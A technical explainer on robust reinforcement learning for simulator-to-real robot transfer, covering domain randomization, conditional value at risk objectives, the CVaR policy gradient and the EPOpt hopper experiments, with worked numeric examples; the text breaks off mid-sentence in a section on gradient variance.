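# Worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives in robust reinforcement learning for simulator-to-real transfer

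## Training in simulation for a machine whose physics is uncertain

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, adjusting it to increase the numerical reward it receives for its actions. This takes too many trials to be cheap or safe on a real robot, so engineers usually train the controller in a physics simulator and then copy it onto the machine. The simulator never matches the machine exactly. Its masses, friction coefficients and delays are estimates, and errors in them can make a controller that works in simulation fail on the machine.

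One response to uncertain physics is to train on many versions of the simulator and aim for good average performance. A more cautious approach aims for good performance in the worst version, or in the worst fraction of all simulated attempts. The usual measure of performance in that worst fraction is conditional value at risk (CVaR), long used in finance. The standard way to train for CVaR updates the controller using only the bad attempts, which wastes a lot of simulation. Several later methods try to achieve the same caution with less simulation.

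### A robot arm and a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) taught a seven-jointed arm to push a puck across a table to a target. About 25 times a second, the controller receives a state, 52 numbers that describe the joints, the gripper and the puck, and outputs an action, a target angle for each joint. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is a neural network with weights θ. It is written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ because in general it gives a probability for each action $a$ in state $s$, so that the arm can try different actions during training.

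One attempt lasts 100 steps, roughly four seconds. The record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, τ. The reward at each step is 0 if the puck lies within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, and the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t .$$

Without discounting, an attempt in which the puck arrives after 40 steps and stays there has a return of −40. If the puck never arrives, the return is −100.

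Training has to find weights with a high expected return. A policy gradient method estimates which small change of θ would raise the expected return, makes that change, and repeats the process with fresh trajectories. The estimate does not require a derivative of the simulator, which is the main reason the method suits robots. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, derives it from the probability of a trajectory:

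$$p_\theta(\tau)=\underbrace{p(s_0)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{start and physics}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{policy}}.$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy terms in the sum contain θ. The physics terms therefore vanish on differentiation, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

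In practice, the program runs the policy many times and weights the actions of each trajectory by its return. Puck returns are never positive, so the raw formula makes every sampled action less likely, though less so for better attempts. Programmers usually subtract a baseline from each return before weighting. With a baseline of −60, the attempt that returned −40 gets a weight of +20 and its actions become more likely, while the attempt that returned −100 gets a weight of −40. A baseline chosen independently of the sampled actions leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a good one makes the estimate less noisy. Peng and colleagues used a related method that reuses stored trajectories, but the standard CVaR method modifies the plain version described here.

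### Why one simulator setting is not enough

The transition distribution $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ describes all of the simulator's physics. Mass, friction, damping and delay are dynamics parameters, which determine how the simulator responds to an action. A simulator setting, written ξ, specifies a value for every dynamics parameter. Training at a single ξ produces a policy fitted to that ξ.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) catalogues the ways a real robot differs from its simulation. Some parameter values are wrong because friction and inertia are hard to measure and change as parts wear. Other errors come from simplified physics. Most simulators treat robot links as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to points or springs. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so the real motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones. Training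 can aggravate these problems because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including motions that succeed only because of a modelling error.

The survey separates the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's expected return between them:

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| .$$

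Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but Aljalbout and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary if the policy tolerates the differences between the simulator and the real machine. A small performance gap is not enough by itself, because a policy that fails equally badly on both has a gap of zero.

Peng and colleagues sent the same target motion to the simulated arm and the real one and recorded clearly different joint movements. On the puck task, a policy trained at one physics setting succeeded in 51% of simulated attempts with varied physics, but in none of ten attempts on the real arm.

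Better simulators have not removed the problem. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for their two-wheeled robot without any randomization. It survived 88 to 97% of simulated runs, depending on terrain difficulty, but policies trained this way made the physical robot vibrate strongly and fall immediately. A policy trained with randomization for the same number of iterations survived fewer simulated runs (78 to 94%), so the simulated survival rate did not predict the failure on the physical robot. However, Jenelten and colleagues switched off the simulated sensor noise along with the varied physics, and the comparison therefore does not show how much of the failure came from training without varied physics.

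A purely simulated test can isolate the effect of one parameter. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, then tested each policy at other masses with everything else unchanged. The policies were unstable at masses only slightly different from those they were trained on, and the hopper fell over as it moved forward.

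### Drawing the physics at random

Domain randomization replaces the single setting with a probability distribution $P(\xi)$. Training draws a new ξ at the start of each episode and runs the policy in it. The policy does not receive ξ as an input, because its value will be unknown on the real machine. The policy gradient keeps the same form because the probability of a trajectory only gains a factor $P(\xi)$, which does not depend on θ and so drops out of the gradient of the log-probability along with the other physics terms.

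Randomizing the simulator predates the puck experiment. Several groups had randomized textures and lighting to transfer vision systems, and Peng and colleagues credit Antonova and colleagues with an earlier transfer to a real Baxter robot, which pivoted objects after training with random friction and latency. Peng and colleagues varied many more parameters, 95 in total, and gave the policy a memory so it could infer the current physics during an attempt. That policy succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts on the real arm, compared with 67% of 12 attempts for a policy trained with randomization but without memory.

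They also retrained the policy with one quantity at a time held fixed, to see which kinds of variation mattered. Real-world success fell to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction and 29% with a fixed time between actions. Each figure comes from 17 to 27 attempts, so I would not read much into the exact ranking, but the drop for timing is large. One plausible cause is that, as Lee explains, many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, whereas a real arm keeps moving.

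The ranges are a matter of judgement and differ a good deal between projects. Current examples include the bicycle robot and the humanoid with extra limbs in *Humanoid SRL* (2026).

| Dynamics parameter | Puck-pushing arm, Peng and colleagues | Bicycle robot, Jenelten and colleagues | Humanoid, *Humanoid SRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.25 to 4 times nominal, per link | 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal | 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal |
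| Friction | 0.1 to 5 (puck) | 0.5 to 1.2 (ground contact) | 0.5 to 1.0 times nominal |
| Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times nominal | not varied | 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal |
| Timing | 1 to 8 ms average extra time between actions | not varied | action delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 ms |

Lee describes randomizing parameters over wide ranges as a tradeoff between robustness and precision. A policy that must work under very different physics may behave conservatively even on a machine that matches the nominal model. He recommends measuring the important parameters first and randomizing only around the uncertainty that remains.

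The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. Jenelten and colleagues found that their simulation software's default sampling concentrated on cases in which static and dynamic friction were equal, so they rewrote it to spread the cases more evenly. Randomization covers only the parameters that someone chose to vary. Methods that adjust the ranges automatically during training share this limit, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

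### Average, worst case and worst share

Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected return of the policy with weights θ in setting ξ. Domain randomization maximises the average over settings:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

A policy can have an excellent average score and still fail badly in rare conditions. If the puck slides off the table whenever friction is very low, and very low friction is rare in $P$, the average may barely reflect those failures, even though the real table may have very low friction.

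The max-min objective goes to the opposite extreme and maximises the return in the worst setting:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J(\theta,\xi).$$

Ξ is the set of settings under consideration, a simple case of what robust control calls an uncertainty set. The formula no longer includes probabilities, so the resulting policy depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of Ξ. If the engineer widens the friction range a little to be safe, one implausibly slippery table can determine how the arm behaves on all the others.

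CVaR lies between the two. Rajeswaran and colleagues introduce it as a "softer version" of max-min. Its definition starts from the return $R$ of a single trajectory, which varies with the draw of ξ and also with the starting position, the noise and the sampled actions. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that $R$ is at most $z$, and let the risk level α be the share of worst outcomes that the engineer cares about. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define the value at risk (VaR) as the threshold below which that share lies,

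$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\min\{z : F(z)\ge\alpha\},$$

and CVaR as the average of these thresholds over all levels up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(R)\,dx .$$

When the return R has a continuous distribution, its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is $\mathbb{E}[R\mid R\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)]$, the average return within the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. Some papers use α for the complementary share, so α = 0.95 in those papers refers to the worst 5%.

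One can also rank simulator settings by their average return and take the worst share of settings. This agrees with ranking individual trajectories when each setting always produces the same return. Otherwise the two can differ, because bad luck can put a trajectory from an easy setting among the worst.

### Ten returns

Suppose that ten simulator settings are equally likely and that a policy, scored on a scale where higher is better, always gets the same return in each:

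100, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 30, 10.

The sum is 710, so the mean is 71, and this is the number that domain randomization tries to raise. The minimum is 10, the number that matters for max-min. For α = 0.2, the smallest return $z$ with $F(z)\ge 0.2$ is 30, since one return in ten is at or below 10 and two in ten are at or below 30. VaR is therefore 30. CVaR is the average of the worst two returns:

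$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}=\frac{0.1\times 10+0.1\times 30}{0.2}=20 .$$

At α = 0.5 the same calculation gives 50.

With so few distinct values, the integral is the safer definition. At α = 0.25, VaR is 60, and the three returns at or below 60 average 33.3. But those three returns make up 30% of the outcomes, more than the intended 25%. The integral includes the 60 at only half its weight and gives 28.

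VaR alone would be a poor training target because it does not reflect how low the returns below it are. If the return of 10 were −500 instead, VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 30, but CVaR would fall from 20 to −235.

The choice of objective can change which policy ranks higher. A cautious policy that returns 65 in every setting has a lower mean than the policy above, 65 against 71, but a higher minimum, 65 against 10, and a higher CVaR at α = 0.2, 65 against 20. Even at α = 0.8, the original policy's CVaR is 64.4, just below the cautious policy's 65. The cautious policy is almost certainly preferable if a return of 10 means a broken arm, but probably not if it means a puck left short of its target.

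### Which trajectories CVaR training throws away

The true distribution of returns is unknown, so training relies on a batch of sampled trajectories. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) describes a procedure that sorts the N sampled returns from lowest to highest and takes the one at position αN, rounded up, as its estimate of VaR. The procedure then computes the gradient from the trajectories whose returns are at or below that estimate.

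With α = 0.2, this rule keeps the trajectories that returned 10 and 30 from the batch of ten above and discards the eight that returned 60 or more. Mead and colleagues and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) both explain that in CVaR training, only the α share of sampled trajectories with the lowest returns contributes to the gradient.

A policy can learn to avoid failures from failed trajectories alone. When a trajectory's return is below the baseline, its weight in the update is negative, so the update makes the actions in that trajectory less likely.

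Discarding the low-return trajectories instead would give a risk-seeking objective. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) use this objective in *Deep symbolic regression*, where a network proposes mathematical formulas to fit a set of data. Since only the best formula matters in the end, they train on the top share of each batch, a procedure they call "essentially the opposite" of CVaR training. On twelve benchmark formulas, it recovered the exact expression in 83.6% of runs on average, against 46.7% for a version of their system with the ordinary policy gradient. On one of the benchmarks, it found a better best formula than ordinary training did, but the mean reward over the whole batch ended lower. With the ten returns above and a share of 0.2, the risk-seeking rule would keep only 100 and 95, so the settings in which the robot scored 30 and 10 would not influence the update.

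## Training on the worst simulated trajectories

Each of the two worst trajectories kept out of ten needs a weight in the policy update equal to its return minus VaR. Tamar and colleagues proved that weighting by the return alone, or by the return minus some other baseline, as in the ordinary policy gradient, generally gives the wrong gradient for CVaR.

### Deriving the gradient

Write $v$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$ and $f_\theta(z)$ for the probability density of the return $z$ under the policy with weights θ. If the return has a continuous distribution, then

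$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v} z\,f_\theta(z)\,dz .$$

A change in θ affects this integral in two ways. It changes the density of the bad returns, and it also moves the threshold $v$, because the tail must always hold exactly a share α of the probability:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{v} f_\theta(z)\,dz=\alpha .$$

The right-hand side is constant, so its gradient is zero. Differentiating the left-hand side, including its moving upper limit, gives

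$$\int_{-\infty}^{v}\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\,dz+f_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta v=0 .$$

The same rule applied to CVaR gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_{-\infty}^{v} z\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\,dz+v\,f_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta v\right].$$

Nobody knows $\nabla_\theta v$, but the previous equation expresses $f_\theta(v)\nabla_\theta v$ through an integral over the tail. Substituting it leaves

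$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v}(z-v)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\,dz .$$

The rest follows the ordinary policy gradient. Replacing $\nabla f$ by $f\,\nabla\log f$ turns the integral into an average over samples. Tamar and colleagues extend the result from single numbers to whole trajectories, where the physics terms drop out as before:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(\tau)-v)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\Big|\;R(\tau)\le v\Big].$$

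With N sampled trajectories, a program estimates this as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R_i\le\hat v]\,(R_i-\hat v)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $\hat v$ is the VaR estimate from the sorted batch. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[R_i\le\hat v]$ equals 1 for the trajectories that the method keeps and 0 for all others.

The weight $R-v$ reflects an exchange of trajectories in the tail. Suppose an update makes a tail trajectory with return $R$ slightly less likely. The tail must still hold a share α of the probability, so the threshold rises slightly and the tail now includes trajectories that were just above it, whose return is $v$. Replacing a return of $R$ with a return of $v$ gains $v-R$ for each unit of probability moved.

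A constant baseline does not bias the ordinary policy gradient, because the probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1 for every θ. But the total probability of trajectories with returns below a given threshold can change with θ, and a wrong baseline then biases a gradient computed from those trajectories alone. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, do the same calculation and conclude that VaR is the only baseline that avoids this bias.

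### The ten returns again

In the batch of ten returns with α = 0.2, the estimated VaR is 30. The trajectory that returned 10 gets a weight of 10 − 30 = −20, the one that returned 30 gets a weight of 0, and the indicator removes the other eight. Dividing by αN = 2 gives an estimated gradient of −10 times the summed log-probability gradients of the worst trajectory. Ten simulations therefore produce an update that only makes the actions in the worst one less likely.

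The trajectory at the threshold always has a weight of zero, so a batch produces no update unless it has at least two trajectories in the tail. At α = 0.1, the same batch would produce no update. At α = 0.5, the threshold is 80 and the five lowest trajectories get weights of −70, −50, −20, −10 and 0. No weight is ever positive, so the method makes other trajectories more likely only indirectly, by making the bad ones less likely.

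Without the baseline, the weights at α = 0.2 would be 10 and 30. Both are positive, so the update would make the two worst trajectories in the batch more likely. Subtracting 100 from every return would change these weights to −90 and −70 and reverse the direction of the update, even though the shift does not affect which policy is best. With the baseline, the weights $R-v$ would not change. Using the batch mean of 71 as the baseline would make both weights negative, −61 and −41, but it would penalise the second trajectory about two thirds as heavily as the first, when the correct penalty is zero.

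Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error has no upper limit. The return follows a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α = 0.5, so VaR is simply θ. CVaR is $\theta-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, roughly θ − 0.8, and its gradient is 1 everywhere. Leaving out the baseline gives $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\theta$ instead. At θ = 10 this is about −7, so a program that followed it would lower every return in the distribution while trying to raise the worst half. (The paper's appendix prints the second term with a plus sign. The slip moves the reversal from large positive θ to large negative θ, but the argument survives it.)

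Even with the right baseline, the estimate from a finite batch of $N$ trajectories has a small bias, because the program estimates VaR from the same trajectories. The bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, and the estimate converges to the true gradient as the batch grows. Repeated updates reach a local optimum of CVaR if the step sizes shrink suitably and the batches keep growing, even very slowly.

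Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. They changed the scoring so that clearing four lines at once earned 16 points and clearing a single line earned 1, which rewards a player for leaving a deep gap and waiting for the piece that fills it. Starting from the same partly trained policy, CVaR training ended with a lower average score than ordinary training but a higher average over the worst 5% of games. The largest difference between the two policies was that the CVaR policy avoided these gaps.

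Their Tetris policy chose its moves from the board alone. The best policy for CVaR may also depend on how much reward it has already collected, since a gamble that is unwise early on may be harmless once the return is safely above the threshold. Mead and colleagues therefore add the reward so far to the state. They also report that the plain estimator performs poorly in practice. They find this unsurprising because it gives every action in a trajectory the same weight, including actions taken after the reward was already lost, and does not use an estimate of each state's value. Modern policy gradient methods address both problems, but they address the second with a baseline, and the baseline in the derivation above is fixed.

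### EPOpt, step by step

EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, combines the selection of bad trajectories with domain randomization. Rajeswaran and colleagues call the risk level ε; written with α, one iteration consists of these steps:

1. Draw N simulator settings $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ from the distribution $P(\xi)$.
2. Run the current policy once in each setting and record the trajectory and its return.
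3. Find the α-percentile of the N returns.
4. Keep the trajectories at or below that percentile and discard the rest.
5. Pass the kept trajectories to an ordinary policy gradient method, which makes one update to θ.

The next iteration starts with N new settings. At α = 1, the fourth step discards no trajectories and the procedure reduces to domain randomization. EPOpt's fifth step uses a policy gradient method, but any method that learns from batches would work.

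Rajeswaran and colleagues updated the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. They set the limit at 0.01 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a comparison at α = 1, learning was considerably better with TRPO than with the plain policy gradient.

EPOpt's baseline is a linear function of time-varying features, rather than VaR. It predicts how much reward the policy will still collect and is fitted using only the kept trajectories. On the ten returns, this baseline would settle near 20, the average of the two kept returns, if it could not distinguish the trajectories by their states. The weights would then be −10 and +10, whereas the formula of Tamar and colleagues gives −20 and 0, so EPOpt would make the actions in the second-worst trajectory more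 likely. Greenberg and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff that makes the gradient biased but less noisy.

Using a baseline mattered a great deal. In one test, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained with a baseline at α = 1 for 100 iterations and then switched to α = 0.1. Performance collapsed quickly if they removed the baseline at the switch. This kind of failure is expected from the derivation, because the hopper in this test earns mostly positive rewards, so an update without a baseline reinforces the worst trajectories. Noise probably contributed too, since training without a baseline also went badly at α = 1, where the baseline does not change the expected gradient.

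The 100 iterations at α = 1 are a regular part of EPOpt, and they let the policy learn the task on average before training focuses on the worst trajectories. When Rajeswaran and colleagues applied a small α from the start, learning became unstable. They attribute this to updates made up mostly of penalties, which restrict the exploration an untrained policy needs to find any good behaviour. Mead and colleagues discuss the same difficulty as blindness to success, meaning that the policy cannot learn from good actions whose trajectories fall outside the worst share.

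### Uncertain physics and bad luck

EPOpt's stated objective differs from what its algorithm computes. The objective ranks simulator settings by the policy's expected return in each, and maximises the average over the worst share of settings:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\theta,\xi)\le y\big],$$

where $y$ is the α-quantile of $J(\theta,\xi)$. But the algorithm runs the policy once per setting and ranks the resulting trajectories. A single return is only a noisy estimate of $J(\theta,\xi)$, so luck as well as physics decides which trajectories the algorithm keeps. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) accordingly describes EPOpt as only approximately sampling from the worst settings.

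Suppose two settings are equally likely. In setting A the policy's return is always 50, and in setting B it is 0 or 100, equally often. The expected return is 50 in both, so CVaR over settings is 50 at every risk level. Across all trajectories, a quarter return 0, half return 50 and a quarter return 100, so CVaR over trajectories is 0 at α = 0.25. In a batch of 240 trajectories, EPOpt would keep about 60, all of them failures in setting B, and discard the 60 or so successes in B and everything from A.

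The two rankings can also select different settings as the worst. Suppose setting C always returns 40, while setting D returns 100 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an expected return of 90. At α = 0.05, the worst share of trajectories consists entirely of failures in D, while the worst share of settings lies entirely in C because its expected return is lower.

Other work separates the two kinds of risk explicitly. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines CVaR over models ranked by their expected return, the same kind of quantity as EPOpt's stated objective. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true model, while aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation that would remain even if the model were known. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an automated taxi. The taxi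 does not know the day's traffic conditions in advance but can learn about them as it drives. Traffic lights and pedestrians also delay it at random on any day, and a disastrously late arrival usually results from both heavy traffic and these random delays.

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return, which covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it, and prove how the two combine. CVaR equals the expected return after an imaginary adversary has changed the probabilities in the least favourable way, without making any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before. The adversary can make bad models more likely, bad luck within a model more likely, or both, but the product of the two factors cannot exceed 1/α.

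In the example with settings A and B, α = 0.25 lets the adversary multiply the probability of any trajectory by up to 4. It doubles the probability of setting B from one half to 1, then doubles the probability of the bad outcome within B from one half to 1. Together these changes use the whole factor of 4 and reduce the expected return to 0. An adversary that can change only the probabilities of settings cannot lower the expected return here, because both settings have the same average return. The unrestricted adversary can make every change the restricted one can, so CVaR over trajectories never exceeds CVaR over settings at the same α.

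Whether to measure risk over physical settings or over individual trajectories depends on the machine. A robot that will repeat a low-stakes task thousands of times has one fixed set of physical properties, and its long-run performance is the expected return in that setting, so risk over settings is the natural choice. If a single bad attempt can break the robot, chance matters as much as physics, and ranking trajectories is closer to what the engineer cares about. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019) take the second approach in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, for policies built from multi-step skills. They maximise average performance subject to a limit on the CVaR of the loss, with physics and chance combined. Including chance is harder to justify when it comes from exploration. During training the policy explores by sampling its actions at random,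 and a trajectory that fails for this reason is weak evidence of how the robot will perform once the randomness is switched off.

Ranking settings properly requires several runs in each. Greenberg and colleagues do this for policies that adapt to each setting from experience, as the puck policy with memory did. They run the policy M times in each setting, rank the settings by average return, and keep every trajectory from the worst share of settings, including those with high returns. If B were among the worst settings, its trajectories with returns of 100 would stay in the update along with those with returns of 0, and the policy could learn from the difference between them.

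The gradient also becomes simpler. The policy affects how well it performs in a setting, but it has no influence on how often that setting occurs, because $P(\xi)$ is fixed. The probability held by the worst settings stays at α without any correction, and the term that forced VaR on the trajectory version disappears:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{settings}}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\theta,\xi)\le y\big].$$

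This is the ordinary policy gradient averaged over the worst settings. Greenberg and colleagues prove that it stays unbiased with any of the usual baselines, including a learned estimate of each state's value.

Running M trajectories in each setting takes more simulation to cover the same number of settings. With 240 trajectories per update and M = 10, a program can visit only 24 settings, and at α = 0.1 it would keep two or three of them. Greenberg and colleagues set M to 1 in their experiments, but each of their runs consisted of several episodes in the same setting, so their ranking averaged out a little of the luck.

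Their result also makes EPOpt's baseline look better than the comparison with Tamar and colleagues suggests. If the physics settings alone determined which trajectories were among the worst, selecting trajectories would amount to selecting settings, and a fitted baseline would introduce no bias. Bias arises to the extent that chance, particularly in the sampled actions, determines the selection. Chance probably has the most influence early in training, when the policy is still erratic, and EPOpt's warm-up phase avoids selecting trajectories then.

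### The hopper experiments

The main test robot in the EPOpt paper is a one-legged hopper that moves in a vertical plane. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes 12 numbers describing the hopper's state as input and outputs torques for three joints. At each step the reward is the forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the hopper falls. A return above about 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping forward for the whole episode without a fall.

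Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four dynamics parameters. Torso mass ranged from 3 to 9 with a mean of 6, ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5 with a mean of 2, foot joint damping from 1 to 4 with a mean of 2.5, and joint inertia from 0.5 to 1.5 with a mean of 1. In each iteration, they drew 240 parameter settings and simulated one trajectory per setting.

To compare risk levels, they trained every randomized policy for 200 iterations, the first 100 at α = 1 and the last 100 at the chosen α. They then tested each policy on a grid of settings. As a baseline, they also tested a policy trained with TRPO at the mean value of every parameter.

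| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (domain randomization) | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 |
| α = 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 |
| α = 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 |
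| One setting | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 |

Randomization alone produced the largest gain in mean return, from 1710 to 3224, but the return was still below 2500 in more than a quarter of the tests. Training at α = 0.1 cut that share to between 5 and 10% and raised the 10th percentile from 1354 to 2848, but lowered the mean return by 5%.

However, the method looks best at the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rose only from 1198 to 1618, so the hopper still did badly in the hardest settings. Training was supposed to raise CVaR at α = 0.1, which is the average over the worst tenth of trajectories, but the table does not include it. Half of that tenth lies at or below 1618 and the other half at or below the 10th percentile of 2848, so the average cannot exceed 2233, well under the level of a hopper that stays upright.

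Lowering α further to 0.05 raised the 5th percentile by only another 44 points, while the mean fell to 2889 and the 10th percentile to 2633. The more cautious objective may have caused these declines, but the cause could equally be noisier updates, since only 12 of the 240 trajectories remain at α = 0.05, compared with 24 at α = 0.1. The experiment held the number of simulated trajectories constant and let the number used in updates vary. This is the fair comparison for someone with a fixed simulation budget, but it cannot separate the two explanations.

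The pattern does not hold at intermediate risk levels. The policy trained at α = 0.5 had lower 5th and 10th percentiles than the one trained at α = 1, although its objective weighted bad outcomes more heavily. The table omits the spread between repeated training runs, so small differences in it are unreliable. But the jump in the 10th percentile at α = 0.1 is too large to dismiss for this reason, particularly since the value at α = 0.05 is similar.

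In the hopper experiments, Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the finished policy repeatedly in the same physical setting with different starting conditions. The 10th percentile of its returns nearly coincided with the average, so the return depended mostly on the physics rather than on luck. Ranking trajectories would therefore have given almost the same order as ranking settings. This is weaker evidence about training, when the policy was still changing and its actions were random.

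The second simulated robot, the two-legged half-cheetah, has a state of 18 numbers and is controlled by six joint torques. The same four kinds of parameter were varied, and the policy trained at α = 0.1 again performed well across the range of test settings.

### A mass that never varied

Two further experiments concern torso mass, because policies trained at a single mass had been so fragile. In the first, only mass varied, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and training used α = 0.1. The policy did well at almost every mass tested, and it did almost as well as the single-mass policies at the masses used to train them.

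In the second experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. They then tested the policy at other masses, all of which were outside the training range. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. This may be because a heavier torso and a more strongly damped joint both make the hopper respond more slowly to a given torque, so training with one partly prepares the policy for the other.

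The result is encouraging because every simulator leaves out some features of the real system. But the comparison policy was trained at one fixed setting, not on the same varied friction, damping and inertia at α = 1. The extra tolerance may therefore have come from the randomization rather than from concentrating on bad trajectories.

### Updating the distribution of settings

All of this assumes that the engineer chose a sensible distribution $P(\xi)$. EPOpt includes a procedure for correcting a poor choice with data from the target machine. The program runs the robust policy on the target once, records the trajectory, and asks how probable that trajectory would have been under each candidate setting. Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution:

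$$P(\xi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;P(\xi)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\xi).$$

A setting gains probability if it predicts the observed movements well. In practice, the program draws candidate settings, weights each one using this formula, corrects the weights for how it drew the candidates, and fits a new distribution to the weighted sample. It then trains a robust policy on the new distribution and collects another trajectory from the target. The update changes which settings count as plausible, and training at a small α protects the policy against the remaining uncertainty.

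Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this with uncertain mass and friction, on a target far from the settings that were likely under the initial distribution. Because that distribution would rarely produce a candidate near the target, they drew the candidates uniformly. The policy's return on the target exceeded 2,500 after five target trajectories, and the method had found a good policy after 11. They estimated that TRPO starting from random weights would need more than 20,000 target trajectories to reach the same level.

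The comparison counts only trajectories on the target, which is reasonable when the target is a robot that can break, but each round also requires a large amount of simulation. Drawing enough candidates to cover two uncertain parameters is easy, but it takes more computation as the number of parameters grows, and would be hard for the 95 that Peng and colleagues varied for the puck-pushing arm.

None of these experiments used a real robot. The target was always another version of the same MuJoCo simulator, and in the updating experiment it differed from the training simulators only in mass and friction, so one setting reproduced it exactly. A real hopper with flexible links or a weakening battery might match none of the candidates. The update would then concentrate on the settings that best reproduce the recorded movements, and the policy could become specialised to physics that differ from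 the real robot's.

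## What discarding the better trajectories costs

In each hopper update at α = 0.1, EPOpt simulated 240 trajectories and learned from 24. The other 216 were used only to find the threshold. Discarding them makes the updates noisier. It can also remove good actions from the data the policy learns from, stop learning altogether when the worst trajectories are equally bad, and make early training unstable or over-cautious. Simulating more trajectories reduces the noise but does little to fix the other problems.

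### Fewer trajectories per update

A program would have to simulate 2,400 trajectories at α = 0.1, or 4,800 at α = 0.05, to keep 240 for an update. At α = 0.05, that is 20 times as many as domain randomization needs for an update of the same size. An engineer with a fixed simulation budget has to accept either smaller batches or fewer updates.

The effect on noise follows from the gradient estimate of Tamar and colleagues. Take a single policy weight, and let $Y$ be the contribution of one kept trajectory: its return minus VaR, times the derivative of its log-probability. Write $g$ for the average of $Y$ over the tail, which is the true gradient, and $m$ for the average of $Y^2$. If VaR is known, each sampled trajectory contributes $Y/\alpha$ with probability α and zero otherwise. This contribution has mean $g$ and mean square $m/\alpha$, so the average over N independent trajectories has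 variance

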